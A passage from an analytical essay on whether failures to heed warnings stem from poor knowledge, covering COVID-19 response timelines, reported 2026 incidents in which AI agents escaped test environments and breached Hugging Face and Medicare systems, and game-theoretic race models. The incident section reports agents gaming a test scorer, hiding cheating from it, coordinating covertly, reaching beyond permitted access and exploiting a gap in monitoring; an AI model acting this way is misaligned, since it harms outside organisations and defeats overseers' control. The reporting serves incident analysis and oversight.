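| 2008 financial crisis | Yes | Assessment, and transmission inside the IMF | Probably for some people, though the incentives would have remained |
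| 1976 swine flu | No | Assessment, which officials did not update | Probably, by keeping the vaccine in storage |

Climate change is enough to show that accurate knowledge does not guarantee a good response, even when that knowledge is public and available decades early. The ozone treaty shows that governments can act before scientists have settled the cause of a problem.

These four cases can't show how often misunderstanding is to blame. If 2008 and the swine flu programme count as failures of belief, the share is two out of four. Even if the four were a random sample of serious warnings, the true share could plausibly be anything from 7 to 93 percent. They aren't random, because all four are famous and well documented, and another author might have picked wars or industrial accidents.

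Scientists understood both ozone depletion and climate change well enough for governments to act, but a major power expected to gain by moving first only in the case of ozone. For AI, it matters whether a government or company that took the danger seriously would benefit from slowing down alone. If so, even a rough estimate of the risk might be enough to prompt action, as it was for ozone in 1987. Otherwise, better estimates will help mainly by making an agreement easier to reach.

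## Was the slow response to COVID-19 a failure of knowledge?

In 1976 American officials acted quickly against a pandemic that never came. In early 2020 most governments waited for weeks while COVID-19 spread, and by March 2024 countries had reported more than 7 million deaths from it. Writers who want to improve societal epistemics cite this crisis more often than any other. It is a good test case because official inquiries have worked out who knew what and when, and every government received the same international warnings but chose its own response.

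### Twelve weeks of warnings

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts, to review the response. The chronology in the panel's *COVID-19* (2021) draws on internal documents, interviews and published studies. The last two dates in the table concern Britain and come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

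| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Wuhan doctors send a sample from a pneumonia patient who isn't responding to treatment to a private laboratory |
| 30–31 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals, the press reports it, and the WHO hears of the outbreak |
| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Scientists make the virus's genetic sequence public |
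| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | Wuhan locks down, while the WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to declare an international emergency |
| 30 January | The WHO declares the emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
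| 16 March | The British government advises people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance |
| 23 March | Britain locks down |

Detection worked well. Within a day of the first notice to Wuhan's hospitals, the WHO had learned of the outbreak from Taiwan's health authorities, a disease-monitoring website and its own office in China. Assessment was slower. The Panel found signs by the end of December that the virus was probably spreading between people, but public confirmation took three more weeks. In the meantime, the WHO told countries that such spread was possible, though the Panel thinks it could have told them to assume it was happening.

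Britain locked down 83 days after the WHO first heard of the outbreak and 63 days after the televised confirmation, so the most important fact was public for about three quarters of the delay. The first 20 days may still have mattered more, since a few dozen cases are much easier to contain than thousands.

The slow response in those early days may also have had less to do with knowledge. If local officials held back what they knew to protect their careers, better science would not have helped much. The Panel did not specifically blame China or the head of the WHO, which Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, considered a weakness of its report, according to the Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021).

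### Why governments waited through February

The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons for it. Most governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and while they were unsure how bad the disease would be, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting.

The first reason is a failure of knowledge. The second is partly one, because waiting does a lot of harm when infections grow exponentially. If they double every four days, 100 hidden infections become 3,200 in twenty days. But waiting can be politically safer for a minister even when it harms the country, since voters may never forgive her for closing schools against a disease that never arrives.

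The British inquiry provides better evidence of what ministers believed, because it has the power to compel documents and testimony. Its chair's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), found that Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and that the country had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that it could quickly expand. Yet people in Britain and abroad had thought it among the best prepared countries in the world. The report also found that advisers were not free enough to dissent, that ministers did not challenge them enough, and that the advice was often weakened by "groupthink", a word evaluators had also used for the IMF's failure before 2008.

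The inquiry's second report, from November 2025, seems at first to suggest that the slow response was not a failure of knowledge. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* states that all four UK governments knew the "reasonable worst case", in which up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and very many would die. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibit *Extract of briefing from the Executive Office* shows that officials in Northern Ireland had written a briefing on this scenario by 17 February. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during that month's school holiday, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair any meetings of the government's emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

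But knowing how bad things could get is different from knowing how likely that is. A minister can read the worst-case scenario and still think it very unlikely. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) notes that the health department had also given misleading assurances that the country was ready. And because Britain could test so few people, nobody could tell how far the virus had spread.

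By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated. The government announced its first broad restrictions three days later and the lockdown a week after that. The timing suggests that a mistaken belief had been holding policy back, but doesn't prove it, because other countries were closing down at the same time and ministers could see hospitals abroad filling up.

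The inquiry estimates that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. This figure comes from a model and would be too high if the model underestimated how many people were already staying at home by choice. Hallett also thinks earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary.

### When the best forecast was 3 percent

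The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex in April 2020, that failing to foresee the pandemic was not the main mistake. He thought nobody should be blamed for that, because even the best forecasters did not see it coming. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

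Alexander instead blames officials and journalists for treating an unproven danger as if it didn't exist. With Wuhan already under lockdown, he doubts that anyone could reasonably have put the chance of a wider disaster below 10 percent. At 10 or 20 percent, he argues, a simple cost-benefit analysis would have favoured quarantines and social distancing. Liptay, a forecaster, made the same point to UnHerd, saying that governments should prepare for an outcome near the bad end of the range even if they expect a milder one.

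Face masks are Alexander's clearest example. Few good randomised trials had tested whether masks protect the public, so health agencies said that they didn't work. He would have given masks perhaps an 80 percent chance of working, which is high enough to justify wearing something so cheap. He concedes that doctors have good reasons to demand trials, because treatments that seemed like common sense have killed people. But a standard that keeps bad drugs off the market can be too strict for deciding whether to wear a mask in an emergency.

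The weak point in Alexander's argument is the 10 percent figure, which is his own guess. The only forecast of the pandemic he cites is much lower. Whether a low forecast justifies action depends on what the action costs. Suppose early measures had an even chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The measures would be worth up to $150 billion if the disaster had a 3 percent chance of happening, $500 billion at 10 percent, and $1 trillion at 20 percent. Buying protective equipment and expanding testing would easily be worth the money at 3 percent, but shutting much of the world economy for weeks might not be worthwhile even at 10. So Alexander is right about cheap precautions, but for expensive ones the accuracy of the forecast mattered a great deal. The superforecasters were also asked only about the chance of 200,000 cases within a month, which must have been lower than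 the chance of a disaster at any time in 2020.

Even if Alexander is right that prediction was not the problem, his examples still count as failures of societal epistemics, which includes judging a danger as well as forecasting it. People misunderstand the evidence if they hear "10 percent" and think "no", or if they take "nobody has proved that masks work" to mean that masks don't work. But a minister might understand the odds and still wait because she fears ridicule. Alexander relies mostly on newspaper headlines and official statements, and we can't tell from these whether someone misunderstood the evidence or was afraid to act on it.

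Alexander's standard for praising people is also hard to test. He admires the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, quoting an official projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander counts her as right both times because the precautions were sensible given what people knew. He may be right, but then no single outcome could prove such a warning wrong. Testing his standard would require adding up the harms and benefits of many warnings, including those that everyone has forgotten.

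### What a trusted AI adviser might have changed

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked what would have been different throughout the pandemic if leaders had had AI advisers with superhuman judgement and good reason to trust them.

He thinks governments would have spent as much as $100 billion a year on preventing pandemics, since COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion in damage. Better surveillance might then have identified the virus when the first patients reached Wuhan's hospitals. AI advisers would have urged local officials to report the outbreak and shown China's leaders how badly it could hurt them. Other countries could have stopped flights in time and learned whether their contact tracing was good enough to contain the virus.

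The US president's adviser would have told him to overrule the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which bungled its own test while preventing others from using theirs. The government would have put at least ten times as much extra money into vaccines, and European countries would not have lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over the price. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, would have made vaccines available months sooner. Shulman expects similar gains in decisions about school closures. He also thinks an AI system that conservatives trusted could have told them that opposition to vaccines was killing their own voters.

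Several of these changes did not depend on new knowledge. Shulman himself says it was widely known that pandemics would return. The Panel counted 16 reports since 2009 on how to prepare for them, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. A commission in 2016 asked for an extra $4.5 billion a year and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century, or $60 billion a year. Preventing 8 percent of that loss would have covered the spending. Since governments did not act on most of this advice, they might not have acted on similar advice from an AI.

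Shulman answers that people would find such advice harder to ignore. If everyone knows what a trusted system recommends, an official who follows it has an excuse if things go wrong, and one who rejects it will look negligent. The adviser would help mainly by creating common knowledge, which changes what officials can be blamed for. Better epistemics could plausibly improve incentives in this way, but doing so requires far more trust than a good forecast does.

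The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a sceptic's objection that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there must be something to learn, and AI could put far more effort into learning it. The 3 percent forecast gives some reason to doubt this, because it came from people with a record of forecasting better than others.

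Wiblin also suggested that many people would distrust even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman replied that leaders could act without convincing everyone, using AI systems that their own allies had built or checked. But Wiblin pointed out that politics is also a struggle for power, and that an opposition party could ask its AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman thinks most people would find this appalling, and that the tactic works only if voters blame the wrong side. He argues that if even 5 percent of voters used AI to work out who was responsible, politicians would have a strong reason to behave. That argument depends on voters trusting the AI's account of who was to blame, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about distrust.

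### The same alarm in different countries

All governments received the WHO's alert on 5 January and its declaration on 30 January, but only a minority responded quickly. Among the 28 countries the Panel studied, China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam tried to stop the virus from spreading at all, and countries that recognised the threat early did much better than those that waited.

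*Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (Harvard Gazette, 2021) reports that the Panel concluded the pandemic was preventable, partly because death tolls stayed low in several countries that acted right after the declaration. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. New Zealand's success shows that an island could keep the virus out, which is much easier than eliminating it everywhere. The Panel also picked its 28 countries partly for their especially good or bad results, so those countries can't show how often early action works.

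Countries with the same facts made different decisions. Self-interest explains less of this than it does for climate change, because a country that contained the virus protected its own people even if others did nothing. Experience with SARS is a better explanation. The 2003 epidemic had hit East and South-East Asia hardest, so officials there had reason to take another coronavirus seriously. But SARS had also left them with new agencies and clear chains of command, so nobody can say how much of their response was due to their beliefs and how much to their preparations.

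The Panel found that none of the main preparedness scores had predicted which countries would do well. The United States ranked first on one of them, the Global Health Security Index, although it scored zero for public confidence in government.

According to the Panel, the scores took too little account of political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond quickly and adapt. In the countries with the worst results, leaders dismissed scientific evidence and distrust weakened the response. The Panel also cites an analysis of more than 80 countries, which found that restrictions on movement did not reduce cases in places where many people worked informally. The analysis concluded that stay-at-home orders succeed only if households have enough income to last through them, workers can do their jobs online, and people trust the government enough to comply. The first two conditions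 depend on money and equipment, whatever people believe about the virus.

The link between trust and good results is only a correlation, and trusting societies may differ from others in many ways. Trust is also different from accurate belief. It makes people more likely to accept a warning and follow advice, but in early 2020 trusting the health agencies meant believing that masks didn't work.

### Better informed and late again

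Britain's second wave offers a comparison with its first. By the autumn of 2020, British scientists understood the virus far better, testing had expanded, and forecasters had been predicting a new wave for months. If ignorance had caused the delay in spring, we would expect the governments to have acted sooner in the autumn.

Most of the UK's four governments were slow to act in autumn 2020. A short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary, but the government didn't impose one. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, and waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers wanted six. Scotland knew no more than the others, but it brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided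 a national lockdown that autumn. All four governments then reacted too late to the more infectious Alpha variant in December, and Baroness Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls the repeated failings "inexcusable".

Part of the delay may have been a reasonable disagreement about values. Ministers had by then seen what lockdowns did to schools, businesses and mental health, and people with the same forecast can weigh those harms differently. But according to the inquiry, delay led to longer restrictions as well as more deaths, so even a minister who hated lockdowns had reason to act early. When the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four governments postponed reopening. They had learned from experience, and vaccines also made clear how long they would have to wait.

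No study has measured how much of the slow response was due to mistaken beliefs, and the causes overlap too much for an exact figure. A reasonable guess is that mistaken beliefs explain more than half of the delay in February and March 2020, when governments misjudged the threat, their own readiness and the consequences of waiting. They probably explain well under half of Britain's delays that autumn, since ministers had the forecasts and the advice.

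## Were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed and acted on in time?

Britain's second wave of COVID-19 showed that people can have good information and still act late. AI companies faced a similar test in 2026, when several of them found that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself, for example by searching the web and running code. None of the known incidents seems to have done lasting harm, so they are closer to early warnings than to disasters.

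### Alarms that didn't reach the right people

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, mostly while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

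OpenAI's 26 August technical report describes signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents going online when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the test, found the message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July a second alarm led staff to a server that agents had taken over. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

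Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. But staff detected the behaviour three times. On 27 June, they recognised what the agents were doing but not how dangerous it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this information had not reached the leaders handling an incident on 5 July, who did not know about the message board or what it meant. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, criticises the people who had the early information for neither halting the work nor telling their superiors.

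Hindsight may make this look worse than it was. A large company gets many alarms, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alarms were harmless. But stopping a test costs much less than a breakout. If a day's delay costs $100,000 and a breakout costs $10 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breakout is above 1 percent. The staff on call already knew that agents were getting around their restrictions, so an estimate of 1 percent would not have been alarmist.

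OpenAI has since changed its default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The response therefore depends less on one tired engineer's judgement.

The general danger had also been foreseen before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, though not ones that could withstand serious countermeasures. This forecast was fairly good, but it didn't lead the staff on call to treat the June alarm as an example of what METR had described.

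### The victim and the culprit compare notes

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI and made it public on 16 July, three days after it ended. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

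On 19 July another alarm at OpenAI, this time about agents attacking the company's own systems, led its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible. Each company had held half of the evidence for several days.

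OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to trace the attack, too long to have stopped it, since it lasted less than three days. Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly. It told Hugging Face the same day, 20 July, told the public on 21 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. This fits Finnveden's view that many dangerous decisions are mistakes, since OpenAI needed neither a law nor a rival's agreement to stop. But OpenAI gave up little by stopping, because the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

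Safeguards against misuse also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

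Disclosure went much worse in Australia. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to parliament by a minister, to trace how news of the breach reached the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach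 nine days after the email arrived.

The news took 92 days to reach that office after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government, and the last nine days passed after the government had been told. The longest delay came from failing to detect the breach, but the 29 days are harder to excuse. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting to find out more. Embarrassment would also explain the delay, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

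A law requiring companies to notify victims within three days would have cut 26 days from the 92. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because companies can't report an incident before they notice it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May. These dates show only the total delay, not whether the companies were slow to notice the incidents or slow to disclose them.

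| Case | Event | Company knew | Public learned | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's part in it |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
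| Google | May | Unclear | September | About 4 months |

The exception is Hugging Face, which was the victim and disclosed the incident quickly. The other delays probably make the record look better than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and its review goes back to November 2025, so some of those cases could have gone unnoticed for most of a year.

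### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

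Their main contribution was to explain why the agents behaved as they did. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. If agents leave their test environment because they will do almost anything for a good score, stronger containment addresses only part of the problem. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents.

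The investigators could say little about whether OpenAI had acted in time, because the company limited their work to 7–13 July and excluded its safeguards and its response. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Everything known about the alarms in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The company had no obvious reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes, but nobody independent has checked whether it left out anything worse.

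METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access American air-crash investigators have, with a law to require it if companies refuse. Air-crash investigators don't need the airline's permission, so they can ask why earlier warnings were not acted on.

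### Two pauses and a shelved release

Besides making repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

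These steps cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who said the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The new safeguards soon failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents on 25 September. But OpenAI later said that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause around 20 September (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day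 pause over security concerns*). The Press Trust of India dated the model's internet access to the same day. If the access and the pause both date from then, OpenAI reacted within about a day, compared with the eight weeks between the first signs in May and the shutdowns in July.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. This is stronger evidence of caution than the halt in July, since the company gave up a product it had meant to sell.

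Before resuming training, OpenAI barred its models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found ways to escape and get online, and OpenAI says it then closed them. The repairs made in August had therefore left openings, but this time the company found some of them through its own testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood, in a separate review published on 22 October, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

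### Promises in Washington, plans in Canberra

The American government relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026: *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Three days before the signing, AP quoted Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

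The accord was still in place in early December and had become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. These measures could help a company notice sooner what its agents are doing. But the announced milestones include no deadline for telling a victim, so they would not have shortened the 29 days in the Medicare case.

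The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power than an accord. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation is weak evidence that the disclosure prompted the government to act.

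China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter a great deal, because if an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But in the July case, OpenAI itself needed nine days to learn that its agents were responsible, and a government can't use a hotline to explain an incident before it knows who caused it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end. Shortly before the talks of 18 and 19 November, Mint reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described setting up a direct channel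 as a goal of the talks.

Australia went furthest. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or don't quickly report cyber incidents. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Under the recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it would only have to "consider" mandatory deadlines. Still, the government announced its plans less than eight weeks after the prime minister's office heard of the breach.

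### Did the warnings work?

One reading is that the incidents were noticed and acted on in time. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", changed its procedures, and reacted much faster in September. It withdrew a model from release and expects to "hit pause" again. If this reading is right, we would expect companies to find the next incident within hours or days and tell the victims at once. We would also expect outside testers to find fewer serious weaknesses each time, and companies to keep up the costly monitoring after press coverage ends.

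The other reading is that companies did what was easy and governments left the decisions to them. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it decided for itself when to resume. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had still sped up by November, so the summer's interruptions did not slow frontier development for long. If this reading is right, deadlines will slip, pauses will get shorter when a rival is close behind, and the public will again learn of some incidents from journalists. Binding rules will come only after a much worse incident. One of the July investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

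The lack of new binding rules is weaker evidence of a slow response than it seems, because less than five months passed between the attack and the White House meeting in December. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists announced the ozone hole. But governments may have less time to respond to AI. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 128-fold in 28 months.

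The evidence on OpenAI's own behaviour better supports the first reading. Its leaders acted within days once they understood what their agents had done, and most of the delay before that came from poor assessment and from information not reaching the right people. Better societal epistemics could have shortened that delay without changing anyone's motives. The Medicare case supports the second reading, because OpenAI knew of the breach for four weeks while the people it had harmed did not.

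None of the pauses showed what a company does when stopping would set it back seriously. OpenAI's lasted two weeks or less, while Anthropic had also interrupted some of its work. The accord's deadlines will be an easy early test, since anyone can see in January whether each company has named an auditor. A harder test would be a pause of several months, with outsiders deciding when it ends and at least one competitor still training.

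## If AI leaders understood the risks, would they slow down?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, so its competitors could gain little from them. A pause of several months would be a harder choice, because a company that stops alone may lose the market to one that carries on. A company's leaders could therefore know exactly how dangerous the technology is and still keep going. If many leaders are in that position, good epistemics may be necessary for a good outcome, but it is not sufficient.

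### Two developers who know the odds

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pace their work, which is safe, or to race. If they make the same choice, they share the market and gain 5 each. If only one races, it wins the whole market and gains 10, while the other gets 0. One racer causes a catastrophe with probability p, and two racers cause one with probability q. A catastrophe costs each developer 50, including one that paced. (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have analysed a richer race, in which teams choose how much safety to give up.)

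A lone racer can expect 10 − 50p and its rival −50p, while two racers can expect 5 − 50q each.

| Risk of catastrophe | Choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 10% | Pace | 5 | −2.5 |
| p = 5%, q = 10% | Race | 7.5 | 0 |
| p = 20%, q = 25% | Pace | 5 | −10 |
| p = 20%, q = 25% | Race | 0 | −7.5 |

At the lower risk, racing is better by 2.5 whatever the rival does. So both race and can expect 0, even though both have judged the danger correctly and could have had 5 if neither had raced.

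At the higher risk, a developer does best to match its rival, whether the rival paces or races. Both outcomes are stable, since neither developer would gain by switching alone. Learning that the risk is 20 percent instead of 5 therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each developer should pace if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. That gives some support to Finnveden's hope that an international race would stop if everyone put the danger at 20 percent or more, but the developers still need some reason to trust each other.

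One sceptical developer is enough to prevent a slowdown, just as one misleading AI adviser could be. A developer that believes the lower risk estimates will race regardless, and its worried rival will then race too. An outsider who saw both companies racing could easily conclude that neither was worried.

Once a rival is racing, a developer's decision depends less on the total risk of catastrophe than on how much the developer would add to it. In this example, joining the race is the better choice whenever doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk. An executive can sincerely believe there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and still think that stopping their own company would barely reduce it, especially if several other companies are racing.

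This depends on how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be. If they would lose 500 instead of 50, pacing is the better choice at both levels of risk, even against a rival that races. Developers who would lose everything in a catastrophe can therefore avoid this trap, unless they weigh the loss lightly compared with winning or think their own company adds almost nothing to the danger.

### Groups that knew where the danger began

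Real people don't always behave as such calculations predict. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a similar problem on 40 groups of ten students. Each player could buy chips for a common pot, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member €0.05, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

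*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) varied how precisely players knew the threshold. It tested 500 students in 50 groups, but its results for the exact threshold and the widest range match the earlier ones so closely that both sets of results may come from the same groups.

| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
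|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when players were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups proposed an average of 166 chips but contributed 77. About four in five players gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged.

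The players who failed understood the odds. In a questionnaire afterwards, their average guesses about the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages. They failed because each had a financial reason to hold back. A player who keeps one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have earned him. Suppose the others are contributing enough to be safe. If the threshold lies within a range of ten chips, keeping that chip raises his chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which costs him €1.50 on average, so he should contribute it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added risk costs him only €0.75, so he does better to keep it. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that keeping the chip becomes the better choice at a range of about 16 chips, and players' behaviour did change between the ranges of ten and 20.

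These results support both sides of the argument. Accurate beliefs about the odds were not enough, but more precise knowledge of the threshold made people cooperate without changing their motives or giving anyone the power to punish them. Climate researchers hope that early warning signs that a tipping point is near will have a similar effect. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this on 40 groups of six, who played for ten rounds. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

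Three of the ten groups that got no warning contributed at least $120, the average threshold. Four of ten did so with the vague warning and seven of ten with the precise one, compared with nine of the ten groups that had known the threshold from the start. With so few groups in each condition, the difference between three and seven could be chance. Two of the ten groups with the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player only $22 out of $40.

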